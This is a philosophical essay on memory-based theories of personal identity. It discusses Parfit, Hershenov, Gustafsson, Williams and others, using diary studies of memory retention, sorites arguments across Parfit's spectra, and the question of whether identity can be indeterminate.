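Hershenov's *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation* raises a different objection, starting with Locke's theory on the simple reading. A woman's earliest memory is of something that happened in 1937. In 2004 she loses it, and her earliest memory is now of something that happened in 1938. If she has existed only since the earliest event she remembers, an event in 2004 has changed the year she began to exist.

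Hershenov compares this with the First World War, which became the first of two only when the second broke out. That change is harmless because the earlier war only gained a new relation to a later one. A change in the date the earlier war began would not be harmless, and the forgetful woman is supposed to undergo that kind of change. It doesn't help to say that one person ceased to exist in 2004 and another replaced her. The replacement remembers 1938, so she has existed since then, and an event in 2004 has made someone begin to exist sixty-six years earlier.

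Hershenov argues that Parfit's chain of memories does not solve the problem. The chain is supposed to connect the woman in 2004 to her life in 1937 even if she has forgotten that year, because she remembers 1938, and in 1938 she remembered 1937. But suppose a blow to the head leaves someone with slightly less than half the normal number of connections with the day before. Then, he says, there is no continuity across the blow, and the victim did not exist last week.

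This argument depends on misreading the half rule. The victim has fewer than 500 connections, but that doesn't determine whether she has enough. Hershenov could, however, imagine a harder blow that leaves her with one connection or none. Parfit would then have to say that the chain has broken and that the woman who wakes up is somebody else.

Even then, the blow doesn't change when either person began to exist. One existed from 1937 until the blow, and the second began to exist when she woke up. The replacement person in Locke's theory caused trouble because her memories meant that she had existed since 1938, whereas the chain theorist's replacement didn't exist before the blow. Hershenov's objection works against the simple memory theory, but against Parfit it becomes a complaint that a blow to the head should not end one person's life and start another's while the same living body lies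 in the hospital bed. Many people would share that complaint, but it doesn't involve backward causation.

Hershenov considers two ways to preserve the victim's identity. One is to let any degree of memory connection continue the chain, though a stroke that caused permanent total amnesia would still end her existence. The other is to let mental states besides memories continue the chain, such as her ability to speak English or do long division, her belief that the world is round, or her desire for food. He objects that these states have little to do with what distinguishes her from any other adult.

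He also thinks that a chain gives up what was attractive in Locke, and he quotes the philosopher Marya Schechtman in support. Locke's idea was that an experience is mine because I have direct conscious access to it, and I have no such access to experiences at the far end of a long chain. David Lewis, another defender of psychological theories, took this loss seriously enough to say that Methuselah, who lives for centuries in the Bible, would literally become a different person after about a century and a half. Lewis's view restores some importance to direct connections, but it also brings back the failure of transitivity that the chain was meant to remove. Parfit instead keeps the chain for identity and says that connectedness matters more, both in theory and in practice.

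### The general who remembers only his childhood

In Reid's story, the person at each stage remembers the stage before. The pattern is different in a case Grice described, which later writers call the Senile General. The officer still remembers the flogging. The old general remembers it too, but he has forgotten capturing the standard and everything after it. Memory therefore connects the boy to both the officer and the general, but it doesn't connect the officer and the general to each other.

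A chain that must run forwards in time, from each stage to a later one, cannot connect the officer to the general. The only route between them goes back from the officer to the boy and then forward from the boy to the general. Grice's final analysis allows this route, because a state may join the series either by containing a memory of another state or by being the object of a later memory. Parfit's analysis does not, since he says in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993), his reply to Brueckner, that psychological continuity is transitive only "when considered in one direction in time".

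Parfit found this pattern in ordinary medicine. Some sleeping pills cause retrograde amnesia. A person who takes one stays awake for an hour, and the next morning cannot remember the second half of that hour. Parfit imagines that he took such a pill nearly an hour ago. The man who wakes up in his bed will remember what he was doing half an hour ago, but nothing he is doing now. Parfit concludes that he is now on "a psychological branch-line", which will end when he falls asleep, and that he is not psychologically continuous with the man who will wake.

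Gustafsson tests this conclusion by asking how such a person should take news about the pill. Suppose someone tells him either that it was poison and he will never wake up, or that it was only one of Parfit's sleeping pills. If continuity with a future person is what justifies caring about that person's future as one's own, and if continuity must run forwards, both reports are equally bad. But the first would be terrible and the second hardly worth worrying about.

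### Chains that run in both directions

Letting chains run both ways would remove this result. Brueckner later favoured doing so because he thought that the officer and the general must be the same person. Gustafsson uses a case of Parfit's to argue that this change creates a worse problem than it solves. A surgeon divides the brain of a man, whom Gustafsson calls Wholly, and transplants each half into a different body. The two people who wake up, whom he calls Lefty and Righty, both have Wholly's character and seem to remember his life.

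Lefty has connections back to Wholly, and Wholly has connections forward to Righty. If a chain can run backward and then forward, Lefty and Righty are continuous with each other. A theory that identifies people by such chains then implies that they are one person, although they are lying in separate beds and one may be awake while the other sleeps. A theory that bases justified concern on them implies that Lefty should care about Righty's future as he cares about his own. Neither conclusion seems right. The same fault made the stranger and Ruth a single schoolgirl on Grice's analysis.

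Forward chains break too easily and two-way chains join too much, so Gustafsson argues that no theory of justified concern based on psychological continuity alone is satisfactory. He also argues against several ways of avoiding this conclusion.

Banning branching is one possible response, but some bans would not separate Lefty from Righty, because two-way continuity is already transitive. Suppose the ban says that two stages belong to different people when some third stage is continuous with only one of them. This excludes nothing, because any stage continuous with Lefty is also continuous with Righty. Other bans do separate them, but Gustafsson thinks any ban is arbitrary in an account of what justifies concern. A person facing division could have reason to care about both futures, even though identity can hold only between a thing and itself.

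Another option is to say that the links between Lefty and Righty have the wrong sort of cause. But Wholly has good reason to care about each of them. If only one transplant had succeeded, the man who woke up would have had everything that matters, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. The links from Wholly to Lefty and from Wholly to Righty must therefore each have an acceptable cause, and the two-way chain uses only these links.

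The best solution allows only forward chains but counts other psychological connections as well as memory. The officer and the general presumably share many beliefs and desires. The man who took the sleeping pill shares nearly all of his with the man who wakes. Suppose that he would keep a thousand connections over a normal night and that the pill removes 40. He keeps 960, well over half, so by Parfit's rule he is strongly connected to the man who wakes. Parfit's remark that the man is on a branch-line about to end fits a theory that counts only memories, but Parfit's own theory also counts connections such as beliefs and desires.

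Gustafsson replies that shared beliefs are common. Lefty and Righty will still share many of them years after the operation, so the theory must count shared beliefs only when the later one depends on the earlier. But Lefty might publish a philosophical paper that persuades Righty to adopt Lefty's most fundamental beliefs. Righty's beliefs would then depend on Lefty's, yet no number of such connections should give Lefty a special stake in Righty's future. To exclude them, Gustafsson thinks, the theory must require the normal cause, which involves the continued existence of a brain, and then it is no longer purely psychological.

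The example is weaker against Parfit's rule for identity than against the general idea. A paper can pass on opinions, but it is hard to see how it could pass on half of everything that connects a person with the day before, including experience memories and unfinished plans. But someone who accepts any cause has no principled way to exclude a device that did pass on that much while both men were alive. A defender of the narrow version can exclude it, because he already requires the normal cause. Gustafsson's conclusion is no objection to his theory, since it describes what the theory already says.

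Gustafsson's own proposal for identity uses forward chains and a carefully worded ban on branching. Applied to the Senile General, with memories as the only connections, it implies that the boy, the officer and the general are three different people. It also implies that the boy and the officer would have been the same person if the general had remembered capturing the standard. Something like Hershenov's worry returns here, since whether the boy and the officer are the same person depends partly on what the general later forgets.

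Gustafsson mentions that one could avoid this dependence by counting only connections between stages with no time gap between them, so that the general's memory of the flogging would not link him directly to the boy. He prefers to use the stream of consciousness as the link instead of memory, and he thinks the stream can continue across dreamless sleep. The officer and the general would then be one person if the same stream ran through both, even if they shared no memories.

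Comparing the sleeping pill with Ruth's illness shows how much connections other than memory contribute to a forward chain. The man who took the pill loses half an hour of memories overnight but wakes with his opinions, attachments, plans and character. If Ruth falls ill at eighty and wakes with only the five early memories, those memories are all that connect her to who she was the night before.

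## Can memories be counted, and how many do people normally keep?

Saying that Ruth wakes with five memories, or that half the normal number would have been enough, assumes that memories come in units and that some number of them is normal. In an endnote to his rule, Parfit concedes that there are "many ways to count" direct connections and that his suggestion would need expanding. He expands it only by saying which connections should weigh most.

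### One holiday, several counts

Suppose Ruth's family spent a week at the seaside when she was nine, and at twenty she remembers it well. This could be one memory, of the whole holiday. It could be seven, one for each day, or twenty, if the landlady's parrot, the wasp sting, Thursday's storm and everything else that happened count separately. The wasp sting could itself be three memories, of the pain, her sister's laughter and the smell of vinegar. Nothing about the week makes any one of these counts correct.

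A proportional rule like Parfit's avoids the problem only if people forget evenly. If everyone's memories are each divided into ten, the normal number also becomes ten times larger, so someone who forgets evenly keeps the same proportion. But by eighty, Ruth has forgotten everything about the week except the wasp. She has kept one memory out of one if we count by holidays, one out of seven if we count by days, and one out of twenty if we count by episodes. She is above half on the first count and far below it on the others, although she remembers the same thing.

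In *Retention of autobiographical memories*, a 2009 online study, 878 people each described one recent event and were tested on it between 2 and 46 days later. They forgot the details faster than they forgot what had happened or when. Counting events would therefore give a higher retention rate than counting details, even for the same people over the same weeks.

Philosophers who need a unit usually just choose one. Baggini (1996), in *Psychological Reductionism About Persons*, imagines a machine that replaces a man's psychology with Napoleon's over a hundred days, one per cent a day. On the first day the man loses his childhood memories, and on the second he loses his fear of spiders and gains a fear of heights. Baggini means this only as a simplified illustration, but it counts the loss of all the man's childhood memories and the change of phobia as one per cent each.

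The number five in Ruth's case is no more certain. Her night on the train included the sound of the wheels, the cold and her thoughts about her sister, so someone counting more finely could credit the later subject with a dozen memories or more. Anyone who thinks five memories are too few but a dozen are enough would have to explain which way of counting to use.

### Memories that need a reminder

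To count memories, we also have to decide whether to include those that someone doesn't recall unprompted but could recall with help. Baggini says a memory connection might end the last time a person remembers the experience, or the last time she is able to. He thinks the second is perhaps more accurate, but that his argument doesn't depend on the choice. The choice does affect how many memories we count. If Ruth last thought about the wasp at thirty, but the smell of vinegar could have reminded her of it until she was seventy, the connection lasts forty years longer on the second view.

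People may have many memories that they recover only when something prompts them. *Adults' Memories of Long-past Events* (Lindsay and Read, 2020) describes two studies from the late 1990s of people who had once kept diaries, nineteen in Bangor, Wales, and seventeen in Victoria, Canada. Each person read eight long entries, written between 7 and 60 years earlier, from a year they had not reread. On average, 2.5 of the eight entries in Bangor and 3.2 in Victoria gave people the surprising feeling of recovering something long forgotten. One woman recovered the memory of a serious romance that she had given up at seventeen for a career. A list of her memories would have included it only if she had made the list after reading the entry.

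The result also depends on the kind of reminder. Talarico (2021) used an app that brought back six years of social media posts and phone photographs, and found that images prompted personal memories better than text. The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar recorded events from his life every day for six years, noting what happened, who was there, where and when. According to Mempowered, a website about memory, the best cue for recalling an event was what had happened.

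Dates seem to be much harder to remember. *If My Memory Serves Me Well* (Storms, 2024) reports a test of Storms's own memory for diary notes written over 24 years. Storms gave the correct date for only 2 per cent of the events and was wrong by about a year and a half on average. This weakens Hume's argument from the days people have forgotten. Someone who cannot say what she did on 1 January 1715 may still remember what happened that day but not know the date.

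A rule that counted everything a reminder could bring back would count too many memories, because a detailed enough reminder supplies the content itself. One of Lindsay and Read's diarists began to picture a fight between a sister and a stepfather only after reading the diary entry about it several times. The sister did not remember the fight. The diarist may have recovered a memory, or may have formed an impression from the entry, as Parfit's climber formed an impression of a shout from his companion's report. A better rule would count a memory as kept only if a reminder that does not describe the event, such as the smell of vinegar, could bring it back. The number would still depend on how many reminders someone tried.

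### Do distinctive connections count for more?

In the same endnote, Parfit says that distinctive connections, meaning those that are "different in different people", should get more weight. All English speakers remember how to speak English, so Ruth's ability to speak it after her illness should count for little. In another note, he says that his criterion should not appeal at all to abilities such as walking and running.

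Parfit uses the idea in an example about people who reproduce by dividing in two, as amoebae do. The first is Eve, and a much later descendant is Quinquagesima, who has inherited some of Eve's factual knowledge and general abilities, such as speaking and swimming, but nothing that distinguishes Eve from the other people in their community. Parfit concludes that the two have no distinctive connectedness, although an unbroken chain links them.

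Gustafsson objects that this weighting makes Parfit's criterion circular. The weights are supposed to help determine whether an earlier and a later person are the same, but one cannot tell which features differ between different people, and so deserve more weight, without already knowing which people are different. Suppose that Ruth has an unusual fear of geese at twenty, and a woman of eighty has the same fear. If the woman is Ruth, the fear may be unique to her and deserve a high weight. If the woman is somebody else, two people have had the fear, so it is less distinctive and deserves a lower weight.

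Parfit could avoid the circle by comparing only people who exist at the same time. To find out whether Ruth's fear is unusual today, we compare her with everyone else alive today, regardless of who any of them was yesterday. Parfit's remark about the other people in Eve's community fits this reading. The comparison still requires telling people apart at a single time, but that is a different problem from identity over time. A psychological theorist could solve it by counting separate streams of consciousness. Gustafsson's objection therefore applies to the note's wording but not to the idea behind it.

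The revised version oddly makes the strength of Ruth's connections depend on other people. If a surgeon copied her memory of the quarrel into a million strangers, it would no longer be distinctive, and she would be less strongly connected to her younger self, although nothing had happened to her. If everyone else died, her ability to speak English would become distinctive. It would be better to weight connections by kind, giving memories of particular experiences a high weight and common skills a low one, however many people share them. But this would not help to compare Ruth's five memories with one another, since they are all of the same kind.

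Baggini makes a similar complaint about the word "direct". When one person tells another what she thinks, her beliefs affect his, and Parfit has to exclude this connection as indirect. But Parfit counts someone's connections with the replica on Mars as direct, although a radio signal carries them. Baggini suspects that "direct" just means "within one person", which would again assume what the theory should explain. He concludes that the number of connections cannot by itself explain what unifies a mental life, and that the kind of connection matters too.

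This complaint can be answered, at least for memory. A memory connection is direct if the later subject remembers the experience from the inside and the memory did not come from someone's description. This definition does not specify whether the two subjects are the same person. Baggini's own replacement for Parfit's theory includes a similar relation, in which someone remembers earlier experiences as if they were her own. Beliefs are more difficult, because a belief someone has kept since yesterday can have the same content as one a friend has just persuaded her to adopt.

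### How important is memory compared with character?

Max More gives a fuller system of weights in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), a dissertation chapter. He lists eight kinds of psychological feature: memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects. He ranks memories lowest and ordinary beliefs just above them. Dispositions, such as being timid or generous, matter considerably more, and values and projects matter most. He defines values as desires that someone is committed to or that many of her other desires support, and projects as long-term aims that give structure to a life.

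More ranks memory low because someone could gain another person's memories and still have a completely different character, as in his example of a timid man who remembers being Churchill. The man would interpret the new memories through his existing personality, so he might react to them with different emotions and draw different lessons. More thinks that when a memory matters, it is because of its effects on other features, such as intentions and beliefs. In his view, people would recognise a man far more easily if an accident erased all his specific memories but left his values, projects and basic dispositions than if the reverse happened.

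More also weights features of the same kind by how central they are. A feature is more central if many others depend on it, if it affects many areas of life, if it lasts, if it overrides features that conflict with it, or if the person would think herself fundamentally changed without it. A memory of overcoming a long-standing obstacle may be more central than one of a visit to the beach. One finds how connected someone is to her earlier self by weighting each feature and adding up the results. More gives no figures and warns against false precision.

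Some invented figures show how much the weights could matter. Suppose that Ruth normally has 1,000 features, made up of 700 memories, 250 beliefs, 40 dispositions and 10 values and projects. She loses every memory and keeps everything else. If each feature counts equally, she keeps 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent. Now let a memory count for 1, a belief for 2, a disposition for 20, and a value or project for 100. The total is 700 + 500 + 800 + 1,000, or 3,000, and she keeps 2,300 of it, about 77 per cent. The choice of weights therefore determines whether she keeps more than half of the total. A subject with five of Ruth's memories and none of her other features scores 0.5 per cent with equal weights and less than 0.2 per cent with unequal ones.

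More's weighting can also conflict with Parfit's. Honesty may be central to Ruth's personality even though millions of other people value it too. Her memory of the quarrel over the coat is distinctive, because nobody else remembers it from her side, but it may have had little effect on anything else about her.

More's argument about the accident concerns how easily other people would recognise the man, which depends on how similar he is to his earlier self. A man whose values changed overnight might be unrecognisable and still be numerically the same person. More has good reasons to think that values and projects explain more of someone's personality than memories do, but he would need a further argument to show that they contribute more to making someone the same person. He doesn't claim that identity requires a high score, since he thinks psychological continuity is enough for someone to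 go on existing.

### What diary studies have found

Most of what psychologists know about how long people keep ordinary memories comes from diaries. Marigold Linton recorded events every day for six years, 5,500 in total, and later tested herself on them. According to a University of Oregon course page, her retention rate began to decline after 18 months. Storms had made 2,691 notes about events over 24 years without planning to use them in a study, and had never reread them. Storms remembered less than two thirds of the events.

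The two results are hard to compare. Linton recorded about two and a half events a day and Storms about one every three days, so they had different standards for what was worth writing down. Both tested their memory with written records, so the results are weak evidence of how much they would have recalled unprompted.

People are often surprised by what they have forgotten. In the Lindsay and Read studies, 29 of the 36 diarists found at least one entry about a seemingly memorable event that they could not remember at all. On average, this happened with 2.4 of the eight entries. One person had forgotten teaching a sister to ride a bicycle, and another had forgotten suffering from depression. A third could not remember a call from his dead girlfriend's mother on his seventeenth birthday. One participant remarked, "I could have been reading someone else's diary." The counts may understate how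 much people had forgotten, since they include only the lapses that surprised them.

The memories that last are not always the most important ones. In the online study of 878 people, participants remembered an event better if it was pleasant, if similar events happened often, or if they had thought or talked about it since. To the researchers' surprise, the event's importance and emotional intensity made no difference. The study covered intervals of only a few weeks, so importance may still matter over decades. But if the same pattern holds over longer periods, Ruth's five memories may have survived because she often told those stories, and their survival wouldn't show that they were central to who she was.

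Almost nobody remembers infancy. Lindsay and Read put the end of this childhood amnesia at the age of two or three. If identity required even one direct memory, almost no adult would be the same person as the one-year-old they grew from. A chain theory can avoid this result if small children keep enough connections from each day to the next. Adults' failure to recall infancy doesn't rule this out, because a baby could remember something the next day and still forget it later.

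### What is the normal number?

Parfit's rule depends on how many connections nearly everyone has from one day to the next, which none of these studies measured. Linton, Wagenaar, Storms and Talarico each studied one person's memory. The 878 people in the online study contributed one event each, and the shortest interval was two days. Nobody tried to count all of a person's memories. People couldn't simply estimate the number themselves, either. Lindsay and Read cite research in which young adults who had to recall more than a few childhood events then lowered their estimates of how complete their childhood memories were.

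The studies suggest that people lose established memories slowly. Someone who forgot a third of them in a year, at a steady daily rate, would lose only about 0.1 per cent a day. By this count, a healthy person never comes close to losing half her memories overnight. But if every glance and remark from the day before counts as a separate experience, most of them may be gone by the next morning. Parfit's rule can allow for this, because it compares Ruth with other people rather than with a perfect record of the previous day. The rule still needs a unit of counting, because someone who remembers only the outline of yesterday may remember a normal number of events but very few details.

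The phrase "nearly every actual person" causes another difficulty, because nearly every life includes infancy. If the phrase is taken literally, the normal number can be no higher than the number a newborn has from one day to the next, and half of that would be a very low standard for an adult. A few lines later Parfit speaks of "nearly all adults", which is probably what he meant. But a small child might then have less than half the normal number, and the rule would not determine whether she survives the night.

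Adults also vary widely. Some healthy people have severely deficient autobiographical memory. They know facts about their past but cannot relive it, and they still hold jobs and look after families. People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on most days going back years or decades. Neither group changes the normal number, since it is one that nearly everyone reaches. But a person in the first group might have far less than half the normal number of experience memories. If only those memories counted, the rule would not guarantee that she survives an ordinary night. This is a good reason for Parfit to count beliefs, desires and intentions too.

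### Memories that people reconstruct

People partly reconstruct the past when they remember it, and their beliefs and desires influence the result. Psychologists have therefore rejected a common picture of memory, which Lindsay and Read describe as a library of videotapes, one for each experience. If that picture were accurate, someone could in principle count the tapes and see which were missing. Lindsay and Read think that people who forget something may just lack a reminder that would bring it back, and do not assume that the information has disappeared from the brain.

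Reconstruction can produce a memory of something that never happened. Lindsay, Read and two colleagues asked adults whether they had seen cigarette advertisements on television as children. American and Canadian television stopped showing them in 1971. More than half of the respondents born after that said they had seen one, and about a third claimed to remember it. A few may have seen one abroad. Lindsay and Read suggest that the others built the memory from television advertisements for other products, cigarette advertisements in magazines, and films in which people smoked.

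Such a memory matches no single experience, so it would not count as a memory in the sense that Ruth's five do. But it derives from real experiences, perhaps dozens. Someone counting connections could reasonably treat it as no connection, or as a small part of many connections.

Accurate memories can also combine several sources. In Ruth's memory of the quarrel, her sister's words might come from the quarrel, the colour of the coat from a photograph, and the order of events from years of retelling. Parfit requires a memory to depend causally on the experience, but he doesn't say how much of its content must do so. He could allow partial connections, since he thinks connectedness comes in degrees. A threshold would then be an amount of connection rather than a number of memories. Even this may be too simple for mental holists, since Baggini notes that they doubt thoughts are separate items.

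If memories can be partial, two subjects who remember the same five episodes of Ruth's life may have kept very different amounts of it. One might remember the fall from the jetty down to the taste of the water, while the other remembers only falling and has unknowingly filled in the rest.

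## Is there a point at which too few memories remain?

If personal identity requires a minimum number of memories or amount of connection, someone who falls below that minimum overnight ceases to exist, and a different person wakes up in her bed. The English philosopher Bernard Williams questioned this on the grounds that people who expect to be in pain tomorrow do not seem comforted by knowing they will have lost their memories by then.

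### Fear of tomorrow's pain

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, imagines being told that he will be tortured tomorrow, which frightens him. He then learns that before the torture he will forget everything he now remembers, and that he may even acquire the memories and character of another living person. Williams thinks he would still be right to be afraid, because these changes look like further misfortunes and give him no reason to expect that the pain will be somebody else's. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes the underlying principle that future pain "is not excluded by any psychological state I may be in".

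Williams then lists six things that might happen to a person, A, and challenges anyone with a psychological theory to say which of them A would not survive. Noonan quotes the list, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses all his memories and his character changes.
3. A's character changes and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. A's new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
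5. They match because a machine has copied them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. The machine also copies A's character and memories into B.

Williams assumes that A survives the first operation, and he finds nothing in the later ones that should change what A expects to feel. But viewed from outside, the sixth operation seems to be an exchange of bodies, because two people enter a machine and each body comes out with the other person's memories and character. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, says that the case supports a bodily theory when people imagine it happening to themselves, and a psychological theory when they imagine it happening to others. Williams ended his paper unsure which conclusion to accept.

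Suppose Ruth learns tonight that an illness will take all but five of her memories, and that the woman who wakes up will be in severe pain. Ruth would fear that pain as her own, and hearing that the illness will take the last five memories too would not relieve her. If her fear is a good guide to whether the pain will be hers, identity requires no memories at all.

Parfit strengthens the case by starting the pain before the changes. A surgeon operates on him while he is conscious and in agony. One switch removes his memories, another gives him Napoleon's, and a third gives him Napoleon's character. The pain might be so absorbing that he would not notice these changes, and it is hard to believe that he ceases to exist partway through it. A defender of the psychological theory could reply that very short memories, each reaching back a few moments, still form a chain throughout the agony. Parfit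 therefore adds a moment of unconsciousness after the amnesia, so that no memory links the times before and after it.

The fear may come partly from how Williams words the warning. He writes that "you" will be tortured and leaves out the other person, who might have a better claim to be you. Noonan adds that "you will lose your memories" could describe two events. In ordinary amnesia, the brain keeps much of what its past has left in it, and treatment might bring the memories back. In what he calls a "brain zap", the machine wipes the brain. A psychological theorist can say that the amnesiac survives and the zap victim does not. Someone who hears only the warning should be afraid whichever event is coming, because for all he knows he will be the amnesiac. Noonan therefore draws the line between the fourth operation and the fifth, in which the machine wipes A's brain.

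This is a good answer to the warning as Williams words it, but Williams could reword it. If Ruth learned that the illness would leave no trace of the memories it takes, she would probably be just as frightened. Noonan would then have to say that her fear is mistaken. It could be, since people can fear things that will not happen to them, but he would need an independent reason to think so.

### One switch at a time

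Some of Williams's six steps are large, which makes it easier to draw a line at one of them. Parfit replaces them with the Psychological Spectrum, a range of possible operations, each only slightly different from the next. At the near end, the surgeon does nothing. In the next case, he flips one switch, and Parfit loses a few memories, gains a few that fit Napoleon's life, and becomes more bad-tempered. With a second switch, Parfit loses and gains a few more memories and is no longer upset by seeing people killed. Each further switch makes a similarly small change, so in the middle of the range the man who wakes is about as much like Napoleon as like Parfit. At the far end, the surgeon flips every switch at once, and the man who wakes has the same brain as Parfit but no psychological connection with him.

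These are alternative operations, each done in one go, so the Psychological Spectrum tests how large a single loss can be.

Parfit's argument is that nobody can plausibly survive one of these operations and die in the next, when the difference is a few memories and a small change of character. If no such difference matters, he survives them all. Philosophers call an argument of this form a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because the standard example removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 memories, and a surgeon can remove any number of them overnight, always in the same order. The argument then runs:

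1. If the woman who wakes has all 1,000 memories, she is Ruth.
2. For any number n from 1 to 1,000, if n memories are enough for her to be Ruth, so are n minus 1.
3. So 999 memories are enough, and therefore 998, and so on down.
4. After 995 steps, five memories are enough, and after 1,000 steps, none are needed.

The second premise also implies that if some number of memories is too few, one more is still too few. Someone who starts from the claim that a woman with none of Ruth's memories is not Ruth can therefore add memories one at a time and conclude that even 1,000 are too few. This would mean that Ruth does not survive a night in which she forgets nothing.

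Anyone who thinks that 1,000 memories are enough and that zero is too few must reject the second premise. In ordinary logic, this means accepting that, for some number n, n memories are enough and n minus 1 are not. Parfit says of connections in general that half are enough and one is too few. If that holds for these 1,000 memories, n is a number from 2 to 500.

### Changing the brain as well

A bodily or brain theorist can accept the whole argument, including its conclusion. On this view, a woman with none of Ruth's memories is Ruth because she has Ruth's living brain, and memory is not the criterion of identity. The second premise is true because the number of memories makes no difference to whether she is Ruth.

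Parfit replies that a similar argument applies to the brain. In his Physical Spectrum, he imagines a range of cases in which scientists replace between 1 and 99 per cent of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates. In the last case, they destroy his brain and body completely and build a replica from new matter. The person who wakes always has all of Parfit's memories and character. If replacing a few more cells can never make the difference between survival and death, he survives even the last operation, so he does not need his original brain. A brain theorist may answer that enough of the original brain must remain, but that answer still requires a minimum, now of cells rather than memories.

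One might conclude that either kind of continuity is enough without the other. Parfit's Combined Spectrum is designed to rule this out by changing both together:

- At the near end, the scientists do nothing.
- In the next case, they replace a few cells with cells that are not duplicates. The person who wakes has lost some of Parfit's memories and gained some of the film actress Greta Garbo's. He enjoys acting, as Parfit does not, and his eyes are more like Garbo's.
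- Further along, they replace more cells, and the person has fewer connections with Parfit and more with Garbo as she was at thirty.
- Near the far end, the woman who wakes has only a few of Parfit's cells, along with a few apparent memories that fit his past and a few of his habits and desires. Otherwise she is just like Garbo.
- At the far end, they destroy Parfit's brain and body and make a replica of Garbo from new matter.

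The replica of Garbo is plainly not Parfit, so he does not survive every operation. The bodily theorist's reply no longer helps, because the body changes too. Parfit thinks that either one of these tiny changes ends his life, or there are cases in the middle where it is neither true nor false that he survives.

In a similar range of cases from Ruth to a stranger, someone near the stranger's end would have five of Ruth's memories and nothing else of hers. Most people would say that this person is not Ruth. But they can be confident of this without knowing how many more memories, or how much of Ruth's brain, it would take to change the answer.

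### A fact that does not depend on the count

A soul might provide the sharp line. On the simple view, which treats identity as a further fact, how many memories remain doesn't affect who someone is. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm held that whether he would be some future person must have a definite yes or no answer. Parfit's *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* quotes him as insisting that this would be so even if "all our normal criteria for personal identity should break down".

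If Chisholm is right, the sorites argument fails at its first premise. Keeping 1,000 memories would not guarantee that the woman is Ruth, and losing them all would not show that she is someone else. Whether she is Ruth would depend on a different kind of fact.

Parfit thinks this view makes sense, but that the world could have supplied evidence for it and has not. It could have turned out that brain damage always either left the person basically unchanged or produced a completely new one. Surgeons carrying out the Combined Spectrum would then have found that replacing cells made no psychological difference until they reached a critical point, when every psychological connection vanished at once. This would be good evidence that something all-or-nothing carried a person's mental life. But the actual evidence suggests that the brain carries it, and that psychological connections can weaken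 by any amount.

A believer in souls could reply that a soul need not carry memories. But then, as Locke and Kant both pointed out, the same memories could be passed along a series of souls. Ruth could keep all her memories and still get a different soul, without anyone noticing. Parfit's evidence about the brain doesn't count against this view, but the view means that memories are no longer evidence of identity, so a thousand memories would give Ruth no more assurance than five that she existed yesterday.

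### A line that nobody can find

There could be a sharp line even if there are no souls. Noonan describes a theory of vague words whose best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On this theory, "tall" has an exact cut-off, perhaps five feet eleven inches, but nobody can know where it is. If people had used the word slightly differently, the cut-off might have been a quarter of an inch higher, but they would have had the same grounds for their opinions about where it was. Similarly, the way people use "same person" might fix the minimum at exactly 212 memories. The second premise of the sorites would then be false, because 212 memories would be enough and 211 would not.

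Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such a small difference could separate life from death, and equally hard to believe in a line that no evidence could ever locate. If the operations were performed, then at some point along the Combined Spectrum the person who woke would stop believing that he was Parfit. But people can be wrong about who they are, so this would not show where Parfit's life ended.

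Williamson's theory answers the complaint about evidence by explaining why the line is unknowable. It also makes the other complaint less serious, but only by making the line less important. If ordinary usage had been a little different, the minimum would have been 213, and Ruth's night would have gone the same way. So she would have no reason to dread keeping 211 memories much more than keeping 212.

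### A range with no answer

Parfit prefers the other possibility, that there is no answer in the middle of the range. He compares personal identity with heaps. We don't expect further research to settle whether four, eight or sixteen grains make a heap. Similarly, if we knew exactly which of Ruth's memories, traits and brain cells the woman had, "Is she Ruth?" would be what Parfit calls an empty question, like the one about the lapsed club, because "yes" and "no" would describe the same events in different ways.

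Noonan attributes such cases to semantic indecision, meaning that people have never made their words precise enough to cover them. Suppose there are three acceptable ways to make "same person" precise, which require at least 100, 200 and 400 shared memories. A woman with 450 of Ruth's memories is Ruth on all three, so it is true that she is Ruth. A woman with 50 is Ruth on none of them. A woman with 300 is Ruth on two but not on the third, so there is no answer to whether she is Ruth.

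This also explains what is wrong with the sorites. On each way of making the words precise, losing one particular memory makes the difference, so the second premise is false on all of them. But which memory it is depends on how the words are made precise, so nobody can identify the one that matters.

The range can't have exact edges either. If 400 were the smallest number of memories with which the woman was definitely Ruth, there would be a definite answer at 400 and none at 399, so the same puzzle about losing a single memory would arise there. The invented figures therefore illustrate how the view works, but they don't show which side of a boundary five memories fall on. Parfit says only that he would survive the first few operations in the Psychological Spectrum, that he would not survive the last, and that for many of those in between, the question of whether he would survive has no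 answer.

Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon each published an argument that limits where this vagueness can be. Suppose the vagueness were in Ruth herself and not in the words. Ruth would then have the property that it is indeterminate whether she is the woman who wakes. The woman who wakes lacks this property, because she is definitely herself. Since one thing cannot both have and lack a property, Ruth is not that woman, and the question of whether she is had a definite answer after all. Others have disputed the argument, but Noonan finds it conclusive and infers that the vagueness must be in language. Oddly, this means that on the evening before such an operation, "Ruth" could name at least two things, one that ends that night and one that continues, so when Ruth said "I", there would be no single thing she definitely meant.

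Williams objected to indeterminate cases because of what they would mean for the person facing one. A prisoner who hears that one of five people will be tortured knows what to fear, because he may be the one. But suppose he hears that the victim will be someone of whom it is neither true nor false that he is the prisoner. Williams says that this has "no comprehensible representation in my expectations". The philosopher Richard Swinburne added that moderate fear would not be appropriate either, because the victim will suffer the whole torture.

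Noonan accepts that the prisoner may not know what to feel, but he denies that this makes the situation impossible. He sees no reason to expect people to have a fitting emotion ready for every kind of event, including kinds they have never experienced. This seems right. Williams has shown that such a case would be bewildering. That supports Parfit's remark that his own view is hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the question must have an answer.

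A parliament could decree a minimum of, say, 200 memories, which might help settle who owned Ruth's house. But Williams points out that a change in how others agree to speak should not relieve anyone's fear of being tortured. Parfit similarly argues that a line drawn across his Combined Spectrum would be arbitrary. It would therefore be irrational to regard the case on one side as good as ordinary survival and the case just across the line as bad as death.

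### Methuselah

Unlike the surgeon's switches, slow forgetting really happens, and its effects would be extreme in a long enough life. In David Lewis's example, Methuselah lives for 969 years, and his connections with his earlier self fade out over 137 years. At 900 he has none of the memories, ambitions or character traits he had at 24, and Lewis counts him as literally a different person.

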